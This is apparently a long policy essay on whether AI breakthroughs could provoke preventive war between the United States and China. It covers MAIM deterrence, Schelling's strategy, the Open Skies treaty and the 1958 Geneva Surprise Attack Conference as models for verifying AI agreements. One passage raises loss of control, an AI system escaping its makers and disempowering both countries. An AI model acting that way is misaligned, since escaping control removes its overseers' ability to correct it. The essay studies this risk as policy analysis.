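Rendall and colleagues think that advanced AI might let countries make binding commitments. Delaney suggests, for example, that the United States might write into the rules governing its models that they must not help it overthrow foreign governments, and that they must block attempts to build a successor without that rule. He doubts that Washington would limit itself this much. Neither paper shows how Beijing would check that such a rule was in the models and would stay there.

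Schelling's account of false alarms applies to AI breakthroughs better than his matrix does. An intelligence agency watching for a breakthrough can miss a real one or mistake an ordinary new model for one, and the more its government fears the rival, the more false alarms it will accept. The agency has more time than a radar crew, though, and can spend weeks checking a suspicion about a data centre.

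Preemption can also return later. If the leading state expects a preventive strike on its data centres, it has a reason to disable the missiles or hacking units that would carry it out, and the weaker state has a reason to expect that. The two governments are then in much the same position as the householder and the burglar. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller includes attacks on such forces among the ways to protect an AI programme, and warns that they could set off a major war.

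Racing may follow a different logic from attacking. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and a faster one that neglects safety. In the model, exactly one of them will build AGI. Each is more likely to accelerate if being first is worth more than the perceived risks of haste. If the risks are greater, both may still accelerate, but an agreement to slow down becomes more stable.

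This matters for openness because a state in Schelling's matrix wants to hold back if it is sure its rival will. In a prisoner's dilemma, it prefers to race even then, so proof of the rival's restraint isn't enough to stop it. Abraham and colleagues also assume that both countries have the same information, so their model can't show what a secret breakthrough would do.

### The argument from breakthrough to war

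For a breakthrough to lead to war, five claims must all be true: the lead can be sudden, it can give its holder a decisive strategic advantage, rivals will notice in time to act, they can stop the holder by force, and they will prefer the risk of war to waiting.

In "Superintelligence Strategy", Hendrycks and colleagues accept something close to all five, but they expect the threat of sabotage to keep the peace. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Delaney separates the descriptive claim that such threats will restrain the leader from the normative claim that governments should try to make this standoff stronger and more stable.

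**The lead can be sudden.** The best argument for this is that AI research could speed itself up. Delaney argues that once one side has automated AI research, a small lead could grow rapidly, because algorithms and chip production can both improve by many orders of magnitude. Mazarr, who expects many small steps, replies that more intelligence won't bring matching gains in fields such as biology and strategic decision-making, which are too complex and too subject to chance. He also thinks that superintelligence will require new training methods and more varied hardware, which would make its arrival more uneven. Delaney's argument is stronger when applied to laboratory discoveries, but Mazarr's is stronger for everything that has to happen after them.

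**The lead can be decisive.** Delaney describes how better AI could strengthen the leader's economy, then expand its industrial capacity, and finally give it new weapons, while the leader also uses its AI to interfere with rivals' projects. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, disputes that these gains would follow automatically. It argues that AGI would have to carry out specific valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives, and that this could sometimes prove unworkable. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* likewise argues that the military benefit of being first is easy to overstate, because armies in a hard war adapt to what their opponents do.

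Some writers think nobody can say in advance what a superintelligence could not do. Rendall and colleagues compare people who speculate about whether one could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon has a good answer in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. If we may assume a superintelligence has any power that physics allows, no precaution is ever enough, and the only rational policy would be to destroy all AI work everywhere at once. He prefers to start with what even a superintelligence would struggle to do. For example, it could not predict which way a general will attack if the general decides by tossing a coin in private.

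**Rivals will notice in time.** Delaney expects China to follow American AI closely, because its spies are capable and the laboratories' security is probably too weak to keep them out. He also expects the critical period to last months or years. A much shorter period might take China by surprise, and the United States might never get far enough ahead to matter if it were much longer.

A government has to understand what technical progress means as well as notice it. Delaney observes that influential people in China are more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence, so China might observe progress accurately and still draw the wrong conclusion. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which could make them careless about safety but also less inclined to start a war over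 it.

The leader's own government might be poorly informed too. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants first read intelligence reports of a $200 billion Chinese programme to reach AGI within 12 months. They then learned that a leading American company said it had reached what it considered AGI. Participants stressed that the US government needed to understand frontier AI at home as well as abroad.

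**Rivals can stop it by force.** Delaney lists possible attacks in order of escalation, from cyberattacks on training runs and covert sabotage, such as paying criminals to cut a data centre's cables, through the assassination of researchers and conventional missile strikes, to nuclear weapons. The most extreme option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the United States so that the electromagnetic pulse wrecks electronics across much of the country. The argument that one of these attacks would work is that the chips sit in a few large, fragile places. Delaney also suggests that, without damaging anything, China could claim to have hidden malicious code in an American model, and the United States might then no longer dare to use it for military work.

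Mazarr, however, had doubted that either country could hit enough targets without nuclear weapons. The leader could also put its computers underground or spread its training over many sites. How well force works also depends on the kind of breakthrough it is meant to stop. If the leader is ahead because it has more chips, destroying chips will set it back. If it has discovered a better method, a missile can delay its use, but the researchers will still know the method. If the leader already has a dangerous capability, striking its data centres may come too late.

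MAIM's supporters want sabotage to stay possible, because the threat depends on it, but they also want it to stay limited. According to Delaney, a government that wanted MAIM to work could build data centres in remote places so that an attack would kill fewer people. It could also stop short of the highest standard of cybersecurity so that rivals could see in and use hackers instead of missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues call for transparency into data centres for a similar reason. They suggest that AI systems might one day inspect a project and confirm that it keeps to its declared limits without revealing its code.

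**Rivals will prefer the risk of war.** States value their survival highly, and Delaney doubts that China would trust the United States to respect its sovereignty after gaining a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues point to the Cuban missile crisis, in which the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war. Mueller mentions Japan, whose government could not accept its prospects in 1941 and began a disastrous war. Threatening to retaliate in kind might not deter a state in that position. Mueller and two colleagues have noted elsewhere that the side losing an AI race could gladly accept a loss of its own in exchange for a larger loss to its opponent.

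As Rendall and colleagues point out, it is hard to imagine a government bombing a nuclear-armed country over research that has harmed no one. Delaney adds that no single moment would obviously justify an attack. The United States could enlarge its data centres and training runs gradually and never give China a clear occasion. This is a weakness of MAIM, but perhaps not a fatal one. Delaney notes that Russia doesn't know exactly what its jets would have to do before a NATO country shot one down, and that this uncertainty still restrains it.

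The state that is ahead may be more likely to attack than the state that is behind. The RAND study *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* compares three scenarios and finds that the absolute probability of war is low, but that a preventive attack is more likely to be used to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. This fits the commitment problem, since a state with a temporary monopoly is at its strongest and waiting lets its rival catch up.

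Some American analysts are already considering attacks on China's AI programme. A CNAS report recommends that Washington hold an exercise to work out when and how it might prevent China from building AGI. The report also discusses strikes on data centres, including preventive ones, as an extreme option if China made a surprise breakthrough. An AI-written summary in the OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026) says the report suggests strikes, which overstates its recommendation.

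How likely is the whole chain? Delaney puts numbers on a three-step version, with the United States in the lead:

| Step | Delaney's probability |
|---|---|
| China expects American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless | about 70% |
| If so, China attacks and delays American AI by at least six months | about 60% |
| If so, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war | about 60% |

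Multiplied together, these give about a 25% chance that MAIM restrains the United States. The same figures imply about a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks and the United States does not back down. Delaney counts a damaging cyberattack as an attack, so this need not mean war, and the two countries could sabotage each other for years without fighting. But it does imply that trying to restrain the leader by threats would carry a large risk of failing after the attacks had begun. The numbers are one analyst's judgements, and a moderate change to any of them would change the result a good deal.

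Leaders' beliefs affect several of these steps. The newsletter Import AI concludes from the RAND study that explaining to leaders how powerful AI may become could help them prepare, but could also persuade them that a preventive attack is worth the risk.

### Whether secure nuclear forces already remove most of the danger

In chapter 10 of *The Strategy of Conflict*, "Surprise Attack and Disarmament", Schelling argues that the fear of surprise comes from weapons that an enemy could destroy before their owner fires them. Either of two gunfighters in the Old West could kill the other, but their revolvers did not ensure that both would die, so each had a strong reason to draw first. If the man who was hit could always shoot back, neither would gain by drawing first. The incentive to strike first therefore depends on whether each side's retaliatory force would survive an attack, and equal numbers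 of weapons do not guarantee that it would.

Schelling shows that the usual argument for disarmament can then lead to the wrong conclusion. Suppose a country can threaten adequate retaliation only if 100 of its missiles would survive an attack, and each missile fired at them has an even chance of destroying its target. The attacker can halve the force by firing one missile at each target, and halve it again by firing a second at each.

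| Missiles the defender has | Missiles the attacker must fire to leave 100 |
|---|---|
| 200 | 200 |
| 400 | 800 |
| 800 | 2,400 |

Two sides with 200 missiles each can just about disarm each other, but with 800 each, neither comes close, so the larger arsenals are safer against surprise attack. In a later passage, which the blog Isegoria reproduces, Schelling adds that a country with secure forces can safely doubt an alarm and wait, and that its calm helps the enemy stay calm.

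Secure forces take deliberate effort to build. In 1958 the strategist Albert Wohlstetter warned in RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that Western journalists had greatly overestimated the difficulty of a Soviet surprise attack and underestimated the difficulty of retaliating after one. The United States later relied heavily on submarines and protected silos to preserve its ability to retaliate.

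Schelling's point suggests that, with AI, the outcome depends on whether a breakthrough could take away a rival's ability to retaliate. LawAI argues in a commentary that whether AGI breaks nuclear deterrence matters more than who develops it. If deterrence survives, a government with secure missiles can fall years behind in AI and still inflict unbearable damage on an invader. Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which has a tiny economy and about 7% of the population of the United States. Its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion, and the United States, though vastly richer, has not been able to force it to give them up.

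Fearon had already argued that a disarming first strike would require too many untested steps. He considers a perfect missile defence even harder to achieve, because the other side can change how it delivers its bombs. It could use missiles that swerve unpredictably, or smuggle small bombs into the enemy's cities the way traffickers smuggle drugs. Russia has been developing a nuclear-powered torpedo called Poseidon, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences.

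Nuclear weapons also make a preventive attack less attractive. In the example of the two states dividing something worth 11, each side lost 2 by going to war, and the declining state chose to fight. If each side lost 5 instead, attacking would be worth only 0.5 to the declining state. That is less than the 1 the rising state can hand over this year, so peace could survive even though the coming shift in power is just as large. Nuclear war would cause far greater losses than this, relative to almost anything two states might be dividing.

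Mazarr thinks MAIM gets this lesson backwards. The Cold War standoff depended on neither side being able to gain by striking first, whereas MAIM would keep each side permanently ready to do so. He would rather disperse and harden AI infrastructure so that no attacker could expect to get away with crippling it. His approach is closer to Schelling's reasoning in chapter 10, though a worried rival would find a dispersed and hidden AI programme harder to watch.

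Secure nuclear forces probably remove most of the motive for a deliberate war over AI, but only if leaders expect those forces to remain secure. China can estimate how many of its missiles would survive an attack today, but it can't inspect an AI system that doesn't exist yet to find out how many would survive in five years. Its arsenal is also smaller than America's. A government that starts to doubt its arsenal may respond in dangerous ways. Fearon accepts that efforts to restore a weakened deterrent could bring new risks, and Rendall and colleagues think a weaker state might be tempted to let computers decide when to launch, citing the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent.

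Missiles are also a poor answer to attacks too small or too deniable to justify using them. Mueller thinks that there must be a threshold below which a state could sabotage a rival's AI with little risk of nuclear retaliation, but that neither side can know the threshold in advance. Fearon describes a crisis between nuclear powers as an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk. Sabotage of a data centre could start such a crisis even if neither government had planned a war.

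Loss of control is a separate problem. Delaney lists it among China's reasons to fear American superintelligence, because a system that escaped its makers might disempower both countries. The missiles that can deter the US government from using AI against China can't prevent American engineers from making a mistake.

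## Open Skies: observation by consent, 1955 and 1992

A government that doubts whether its missiles will still protect it in five years has good reason to want to know more about its rival's AI programme. It can spy, or the rival can agree to be observed. Eisenhower's Open Skies was the Cold War's best-known plan for observation by consent, and 25 countries eventually signed a version of it.

### Eisenhower's offer

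In July 1955 the leaders of the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France met in Geneva, with disarmament on the agenda. Eisenhower admitted that his government had found no inspection method that could make certain a country had got rid of its nuclear weapons. In his *Statement on Disarmament Presented at the Geneva Conference* (1955), he therefore proposed a step that the United States and the Soviet Union could take at once without giving up any weapons. Each would give the other a complete blueprint of its military establishments and let the other photograph its territory from the air and take home as many pictures as it liked.

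The blueprints and the photographs would have complemented each other. The blueprints were declarations that the other side would have had to take on trust without photographs to check them against, and photographs alone would have shown that a building existed but often not what it was for. With both, an analyst could have looked for airfields that appeared in the photographs but not in the blueprints.

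In a *Telegram From the Secretary of State to the Department of State* (1955), John Foster Dulles reported that Eisenhower's military advisers agreed the United States would learn more from Open Skies than the Soviets would, and that Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, was enthusiastic. Dulles also hoped that such a spectacular offer would spoil the Soviet slogan "ban the bomb". He wanted it to look spontaneous, so he asked that nobody in Washington hint that it was planned.

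Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet party leader, gave his answer at the buffet after the meeting. The American diplomat Charles Bohlen called it "100 percent negative" in his *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva* (1955). Khrushchev said the plan would merely let the two intelligence services confirm the fragments they already had, while leaving armaments as they were and perhaps even allowing them to grow.

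Eisenhower then told Marshal Zhukov, who had commanded Soviet armies against Germany, that Zhukov would have given many roubles for good aerial photographs during the war. Zhukov and Khrushchev agreed that this was true in wartime. Eisenhower replied that in peacetime the same knowledge would reassure both sides. Both sides had a point, because photographs that reassure an observer in peacetime also show him where to aim if war comes.

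Khrushchev had a rival plan to put inspectors at ports and airports to spot armies moving forward. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 256th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955), Eisenhower offered to accept it if the Soviets accepted his, and Khrushchev did not reply. In Washington, Senator Knowland worried that hundreds of Soviet planes on "peaceful" reconnaissance might all drop nuclear bombs at once, and Dulles had to explain that the flights would need relatively few aircraft. That November the Soviet foreign minister, Molotov, said his government might consider aerial photography at the final stage of disarmament, but the Americans wanted it before disarmament began.

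Historians disagree about whether the offer was sincere. Lindley's *Cooperative Airborne Monitoring* lists Walt Rostow and John Lewis Gaddis among those who believe it was, while Jonathan Tucker calls it a public relations manoeuvre. The documents partly support both views. Dulles had welcomed the offer's propaganda value before the summit, but a week afterwards he urged the National Security Council not to treat it as a stunt. He told the council that no state would start a nuclear war unless it was sure of escaping retaliation, and that the plan could remove that certainty by making surprise impossible.

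### Reassuring the rival through his own eyes

Schelling discusses Eisenhower's offer in chapter 10 of *The Strategy of Conflict*. He points out that a government with no plan to attack gains nothing by leaving its enemy unsure of that, even though governments usually want to keep an enemy guessing. Such a government should want to see for itself that the enemy is not preparing an attack, and to assure the enemy "through his own eyes" that it is not preparing one either. The offer treated weapons as tolerable so long as each side could see that the other was holding them in reserve.

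Observation also makes a surprise attack less likely to succeed. In Schelling's condition for peace, P < 1 − Qh, P is the risk of an irrational attack, Q is the chance that a surprise attack succeeds, and h is the prize. If h is 0.9 and surprise is certain to work, P must stay below 0.1. If regular flights gave enough warning to spoil half of all surprise attacks, Q would fall to 0.5, and peace could hold with any P below 0.55.

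But by the time his book came out, Schelling thought technology had made the plan outdated. An attacker with hydrogen bombs needed fewer aircraft, and missiles left less time between the first preparations and the explosions. He called the idea of studying photographs for signs of massing forces "simply obsolete". Observers would now need a vast organisation that could send reliable reports within hours, and eventually minutes, without raising too many false alarms.

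He suggested that states could make the task easier by gathering their aircraft, missiles and submarines where observers could watch them. But an enemy can also hit a missile that observers can watch, and as missiles became more accurate, hiding might be the only way to protect the forces meant for retaliation. Observers might also learn of a temporary weakness. Hurricane winds had once put much of the American B-36 bomber force out of action. It would have done great harm for an enemy to learn of this the same morning, though little for it to know that such damage was possible.

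An early warning also has to be useful. A government that learns that an enemy is preparing to attack can strike first, which is disastrous if the alarm is false, or it can get its own forces ready and hope the enemy calls off the attack. Schelling notes that it can't stay ready for long. Pilots get tired and planes run out of fuel, so the enemy may wait.

### How the 1992 treaty worked

President George H. W. Bush revived Open Skies in May 1989, partly to test how open Mikhail Gorbachev's Soviet Union was willing to be. Canada persuaded him to include both sides' allies. American agencies argued about how much secrecy to give up in return for seeing more. The Soviets objected that American sensors were better, and proposed a shared fleet of aircraft with a central office to process the pictures. The negotiators settled on national aircraft with agreed limits on their sensors. The countries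 signed the treaty in March 1992, but it did not come into force until January 2002, after Russia had ratified it.

Each member had a quota of flights it could make and had to accept. Lindley gives the quotas as 42 flights a year for the United States and Russia, 12 for the larger European countries and two for Portugal. These were maximums, and he expected only four flights over each of the two largest members in 2006. A member could not refuse a flight or put any of its territory off limits.

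A country that wanted to fly gave 72 hours' notice. After its team arrived, it submitted a fixed flight plan, which left the host about 24 hours to cover anything it wanted to keep secret. Both teams could inspect the aircraft and its sensors before take-off. Under the "taxi option", the host could insist that the visitors use the host's plane. Members of both teams flew together, with places for each at the sensors and in the cockpit.

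The treaty permitted ordinary cameras, video cameras, infrared imagers and radar, but banned equipment for intercepting signals. Photographs could show detail down to about 30 centimetres, enough to identify major weapons standing in the open but not to study them closely. After landing, the crew sealed the film in containers and took it to an agreed laboratory. Both countries received copies, and any other member could buy one for roughly the cost of making it. The United States bought the pictures from every flight over Russia.

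The rules let a country show its intentions without revealing its secrets. An army can cover a new radar in 24 hours, but it can't hide 50,000 soldiers moving towards a border. A US defence official described this to Lindley as "Open Skies not Open Spies".

### The flights, the disputes and the withdrawals

By 2019 the treaty's members had made more than 1,500 flights, according to a policy brief in The Fulcrum. The United States accused Russia of blocking flights over Kaliningrad, its territory on the Baltic Sea, and of restricting access near the border with Georgia. Russia denied breaking the rules and said the Americans were presenting normal operational decisions as violations. President Trump announced in May 2020 that the United States would leave the treaty, and it did that November. Russia then argued that nobody could guarantee the remaining members would not share their pictures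 with Washington, and it left in December 2021.

Lindley had written years earlier that such a treaty was useful even if it failed, because a state that refused a flight would reveal bad intentions. The Kaliningrad dispute shows that this signal can be hard to interpret. Russia never closed its skies entirely, so for years the members could argue about whether a restriction was a warning sign or a routine air traffic control measure.

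In 2016 the head of US Strategic Command and the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency also complained that new digital cameras on Russian planes would reveal too much about bases, ports and infrastructure, especially after computer processing. The Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington, replied that the treaty allowed every member to use such cameras and that the Pentagon had been slow to buy its own. The upgrade would have cost perhaps $45 million.

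By then, the treaty's pictures no longer looked very impressive beside commercial ones. In about 2006, when Lindley wrote, the treaty's cameras could show twice as much detail as the best commercial satellite. Ten years later, the Stimson Center noted that anyone could buy satellite pictures with a resolution of 25 centimetres. Critics concluded that the flights were redundant. They had always been able to object that a host with advance warning could hide things or stage a show.

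The treaty's defenders replied that most members had no spy satellites, and that the flights gave them evidence about Russia without relying on the United States to share its own. Members could also share a plane, and in 2015 Ukraine was among the countries that joined American flights over Russia. Since both sides had inspected the camera and watched the film from the plane to the laboratory, neither could easily claim that a picture was fake. The Fulcrum's brief adds that a government makes a deliberate political gesture when it admits a foreign plane, whereas a satellite can pass over a country without its consent.

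These are good reasons for Poland or Romania to have wanted the treaty, but weaker reasons to think it made Washington and Moscow less afraid of each other. The treaty worked for nearly two decades, as the brief says, in the sense that planes flew and members shared pictures. But Russia seized Crimea in 2014 while the treaty was in force, and the treaty then broke down as relations got worse. Lindley himself thinks Open Skies works only when two sides are tense enough to need reassurance but not too hostile to cooperate.

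### Hungary and Romania

The best evidence that such flights can ease tension comes from a smaller agreement between Hungary and Romania. The two countries had long disputed Transylvania, which Romania gained after the Second World War and where many ethnic Hungarians lived. After communism fell, nationalists in both countries revived the dispute. In March 1990, almost 20,000 ethnic Romanians and Hungarians fought in the town of Tirgu Mures.

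Romania proposed a two-country version of Open Skies that July. Talks began in February 1991, the negotiators settled the main points in three days, and the two governments signed in May. Each could make four eight-hour flights a year over the other with a week's notice. France supplied a camera that recorded every picture on two films at once, so each side could keep one. Observers from 17 other countries attended a demonstration flight in June, and the press in both countries was still praising the flights in 1996. The agreement ended in 2004 because both countries had joined NATO, whose members had agreed not to inspect one another.

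Marton Krasznai called Open Skies "exceptionally effective" at building confidence, but he had negotiated the agreement for Hungary and was not a neutral witness. Both governments already wanted to reduce tensions and attract foreign investors, so the flights may have been as much a result of better relations as a cause. Lindley thinks the two countries probably gained as much apparent transparency as real transparency, but that the appearance helped persuade the public in both that peace would last.

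### What an AI version would have to specify

Few people have proposed an Open Skies for AI. The standoff that Hendrycks and colleagues describe depends on rivals observing each other's AI development, but much of that observation would be espionage rather than visits by consent. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the proceedings of a workshop, mentions the Open Skies Treaty only as an example of agreed observation. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) both suggest using aerial and infrared images to find undeclared data centres, but neither proposes reciprocal flights.

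The treaty's rules give a good idea of what the negotiators of an AI version would have to decide.

| | The 1992 treaty | An AI version |
|---|---|---|
| What observers may see | A member's whole territory | Declared data centres or any site, with or without unreleased models |
| With what instrument | Agreed sensors, limited to about 30 cm for photographs | A measurement that reveals progress but not methods |
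| How often | Up to 42 flights a year over the largest members, at 72 hours' notice | Often enough to catch work that may take only days |
| Who sees the results | Every member that asks | The two rivals, a wider group or a neutral body |

Territory has clear borders, but an AI programme may use rented chips in several countries. In the United States, private companies own most of it, so Washington would be agreeing to let foreigners inspect property that isn't the government's. The 1992 treaty also opened private property to foreign observation, and an automated telephone system warned military bases and contractors when a foreign plane was coming. But a contractor who had a day to close the hangar doors revealed much less than an AI company would by admitting inspectors.

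Choosing the instrument is harder. A limit of 30 centimetres suited the treaty because it let observers see armies without revealing most military secrets, which are much smaller. AI offers no similar difference in scale when seen from above. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that satellite pictures are unlikely to distinguish an AI data centre from any other kind, and a plane's camera would have much the same trouble. The 2016 dispute over digital cameras also suggests that a limit that seemed safe when the two sides agreed on it may not stay safe if better AI can extract more from the same sensor readings.

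A monitoring instrument can also help an attacker. Some arms controllers wanted to fit weapons with electronic tags that a passing plane could count. Lindley reports that the idea made little progress because an enemy could use the same tags to target the weapons. For the same reason, a government that worries about missile strikes on its data centres might object to chips that report their location.

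Advance notice would be a serious weakness. Generals can't hide an army in 24 hours, but a laboratory could stop a training run or copy a model to another site much faster than that. Even 42 visits a year would leave an average gap of almost nine days, long enough for a large team of AI agents to finish important research. An AI version would therefore probably need instruments that stayed in place between visits, such as the cameras inside data centres that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests for guarding chips against tampering.

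Sharing the results would be awkward too. Open Skies gave smaller countries pictures they could not get alone, and an AI version could do the same kind of service for states without a strong AI industry. But Russia left the treaty because it feared that the pictures would reach a country no longer bound by it. China and the United States would each want to know who else might receive a report on their best laboratories.

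### A visit that sees the building but not the method

Suppose inspectors visit a data centre whose owner has declared 100,000 chips. They count the chips, check the electricity meters and find that everything matches. Researchers in the same building have discovered a much more efficient training method, but chip counts and meter readings don't reveal it, so the inspectors report in good faith that nothing has changed.

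How much a clean inspection report should reassure the inspectors' government depends on how often a breakthrough would leave signs that inspectors could see. Suppose the government had put the chance of a hidden breakthrough at 10%. If half of all breakthroughs would leave such signs, a clean report should lower its estimate to about 5%. If only one in ten would, the estimate should fall only to about 9%. A government that took the clean report as proof that there was no breakthrough would be calmer than the evidence justified, and the eventual surprise might be worse as a result.

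AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the real example of R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek had built it for considerably less than comparable American models cost, partly through better algorithms, and senior American policymakers said it had surprised them. The article also describes the opposite mistake, in which American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips for an ordinary cloud computing service and conclude that it is racing ahead.

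The inspectors could ask to see the research itself, but then they might learn the method and take it home. A photograph of a bomber on a runway was not much help in building one, but someone who understands a new algorithm may need little else to copy it. According to AI Frontiers, spying to follow a rival's progress is hard to separate from stealing the secrets needed to get there first. A laboratory would therefore have good reason to refuse inspection, even if it had nothing threatening to hide.

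Alternatively, the inspectors could test the laboratory's best model. That would be closer to the treaty's 30-centimetre limit, since they would learn what the model can do but not how it was built. The tests could detect the new method only after researchers had used it to train a better model, and only if the laboratory let the inspectors test that model.

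## The 1958 Geneva Surprise Attack Conference and why it failed

Two governments have to agree on what they are watching for before they can choose an instrument for watching each other. In November 1958, ten governments sent experts to Geneva to discuss safeguards against surprise attack. The experts went home in December without agreeing on an agenda. That summer, experts from both blocs had also met in Geneva to discuss detecting nuclear tests, and they had produced a joint report within two months.

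### The conference that worked

The scientists at the summer meeting, known as the Conference of Experts, had to answer one question, whether a network of instruments could detect violations of a nuclear test ban. Underground explosions and earthquakes produce similar tremors, but the scientists could estimate how often seismographs would fail to distinguish them. They agreed that a team would have to inspect the site when the readings were ambiguous.

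Governments could then argue about numbers. John McCone, who ran the US Atomic Energy Commission, said he understood that if policing a ban on explosions above 5 kilotons took 100 inspections, policing one above 1 kiloton would take 1,800. His remark appears in *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*, in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States*.

The experts had expected to detect underground explosions of 5 kilotons or more with 80–90% confidence. According to the *Summary of Print Volume III* of *Foreign Relations of the United States*, the American test series Hardtack II soon showed that this was possible only for explosions of about 20 kilotons or more. This hurt the negotiations, but the experts' report kept some of its value. The State Department's Philip Farley pointed out that the experts had misjudged how many tremors the instruments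 could identify, but that their rule about inspecting the doubtful ones still stood.

When American officials discussed the report from the test talks that autumn, they generally accepted that it rested on a political decision in Moscow to reach agreement. It was therefore weak evidence that scientists can agree where diplomats can't. The CIA's *Probable Soviet Positions at a Technical Conference* (1958) gave further reasons not to expect similar agreement on surprise attack. The test talks had served an aim the Soviets had long pursued, and neither side had needed to disclose military secrets, since a seismograph can record an explosion without revealing where the bombers are.

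### What the Americans had concluded by August

Nikita Khrushchev raised surprise attack in a letter to Eisenhower on 2 July. Eisenhower ordered a study, and a group of seven under the chemist George Kistiakowsky finished it on 15 August. The group included General Curtis LeMay of the Air Force and Richard Bissell of the CIA.

The Interagency Working Group on Surprise Attack (1958) concluded that observing and reporting alone would give very inadequate protection against a massive attack, particularly one by missiles, and that even unlimited inspection would not be decisive. Missiles were shortening the warning of an attack and making it harder to interpret. An observer might notice an air force fuelling and arming hundreds of bombers, but a missile that is always ready to fire looks the same on the day of an attack as on any other day.

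The group therefore thought that an agreement should aim more at making a surprise attack unrewarding than at lengthening the warning. It saw most promise in limiting the number of missiles while better protecting the forces that would retaliate. This would lower a surprise attack's chance of success, as Schelling wanted, without relying on timely warning. But inspectors could check such limits only if they could go anywhere, on the ground and in the air. The group was less keen on rules to make missiles slower to fire, because such rules would be very complicated to monitor and would favour whoever broke them.

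The group did see a more modest use for observation. If a missile launched by mistake exploded, a government that could see the other side was not preparing for war would be less likely to retaliate with full force. But the group also warned that an agreement might lull Americans into neglecting their defences, that neutral inspectors might not be able to do the job, and that the Soviets might exploit "technological breakthroughs" the agreement's drafters had not foreseen.

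The group also worked out that no inspection could begin before late 1960, so any scheme had to suit the weapons of 1960–63 and later. In *Letter From Kistiakowsky to McElroy*, Kistiakowsky told the defence secretary that the task was very complex and that there was very little time to prepare for the talks.

### Instructions that left out the useful part

According to the August report, the talks were unlikely to deal effectively with the threat of surprise attack unless they went beyond inspection. The US government then instructed its Geneva delegation to discuss only inspection.

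In *Memorandum From Minshull to Killian*, Minshull (1958) told James Killian, Eisenhower's science adviser, about the quarrel behind this decision. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior military officers, insisted that limits on forces were disarmament and so a separate subject. The State Department thought the talks were pointless without them. Officers told Minshull privately that the United States depended on a few types of powerful weapon, so it would lose more than the Soviets from limits on bombers and missiles. They also saw the summer conference as a trap, because they had been told that it too was purely technical, and its "technical success" had then helped push the United States into suspending nuclear tests before any inspection system existed.

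At a meeting that autumn Donald Quarles, the deputy defence secretary, argued that any talk of limits would let the Soviets bring back "ban the bomb". Killian said that every technical analysis he had seen found little value in more inspection for missiles. The officials moved towards a compromise in which the delegates could study limits while preparing but would have to ask Washington before discussing them in Geneva. Christian Herter, the under secretary of state, doubted that the talks would get that far.

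He was right, and the CIA had already explained why in its forecast of 9 September. It predicted that the Soviets would tie any safeguard to cuts in forces and a ban on nuclear weapons, would press for an inspection zone in Central Europe, and might make the talks political from the start. So two months before the conference opened, Washington had good reason to expect the Soviets to insist on a subject that the American delegates could not discuss.

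### Two meanings of surprise attack

The five Western governments were the United States, Britain, France, Canada and Italy. *USSR Note on Surprise Attack Conference* (1958), from the Soviet news agency TASS, lists the Eastern side as the Soviet Union, Poland, Czechoslovakia, Romania and Albania. William Foster led the Americans, who included Kistiakowsky and Jerome Wiesner, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Vasily Kuznetsov, a senior diplomat, led the Soviet delegation, and three of its five named members were generals.

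The two leaders disagreed on the first day, 10 November, about what the conference was for. Foster called it a conference of technical experts and spoke of "reducing" the danger of surprise attack, while Kuznetsov spoke of "preventing" it. The difference mattered because better instruments might reduce the danger, but nobody could claim that they would eliminate it. Kuznetsov said that reliable measures required a complete ban on nuclear weapons, the destruction of existing stocks, the closure of bases on foreign soil and cuts in conventional forces.

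The two sides also had different attacks in mind.

| | Western side | Soviet side |
|---|---|---|
| Main danger | A massive nuclear attack by missiles and bombers | An invasion by large armies, or a nuclear war started by an American bomber flight |
| What to watch | Above all, airfields and missile sites | Railway junctions, large ports and main roads |
| Aerial photography | Whole national territories, as in Open Skies | 800 km either side of the line dividing Europe, plus a zone covering parts of the Soviet Far East and the United States |
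| Conditions | Inspection discussed separately | Inspection combined with disarmament |

Control posts at railway junctions could have warned of an invasion like Germany's in 1941, but not of an intercontinental missile, which could be launched from far outside the European zone, fly over it and arrive in about half an hour. The Western plan, in turn, did not address Soviet complaints about American planes carrying hydrogen bombs towards the Soviet border. A Moscow broadcast on the conference's opening day dwelt on what one irresponsible airman or a technical fault might set off.

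The Americans disagreed about whether the Soviet experts believed their own argument that an attacker must first concentrate ground forces. Foster reported after the talks that they broadly accepted it. According to the *Memorandum of Conversation Among John Foster Dulles, Department of State Officials*, in *Foreign Relations of the United States*, two American generals at the same meeting were sceptical. They thought it more likely that the Soviets, who were so proud of their missiles, were trying to keep inspectors away from the missiles. The generals may well have been right, but the Soviet argument was not absurd. Eisenhower told his advisers that to gain anything from a massive attack, the Soviets would have to get troops ready to move into the devastated areas, and that aerial inspection would reveal those preparations.

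The Western side was also poorly prepared. According to a memo by the American missile experts in the CIA's *Participation in Geneva Surprise Attack Discussions* (1959), the missile specialists from the five Western countries first met on 25 November, two weeks into the conference. None of the allied members had worked directly on missiles. The Americans could not tell them much about either side's missiles, so many of the technical details came from the magazine *Aviation Week*. The missile experts never held a working session with the Soviets, for which they said they would probably have needed a good calculator and some logarithm tables.

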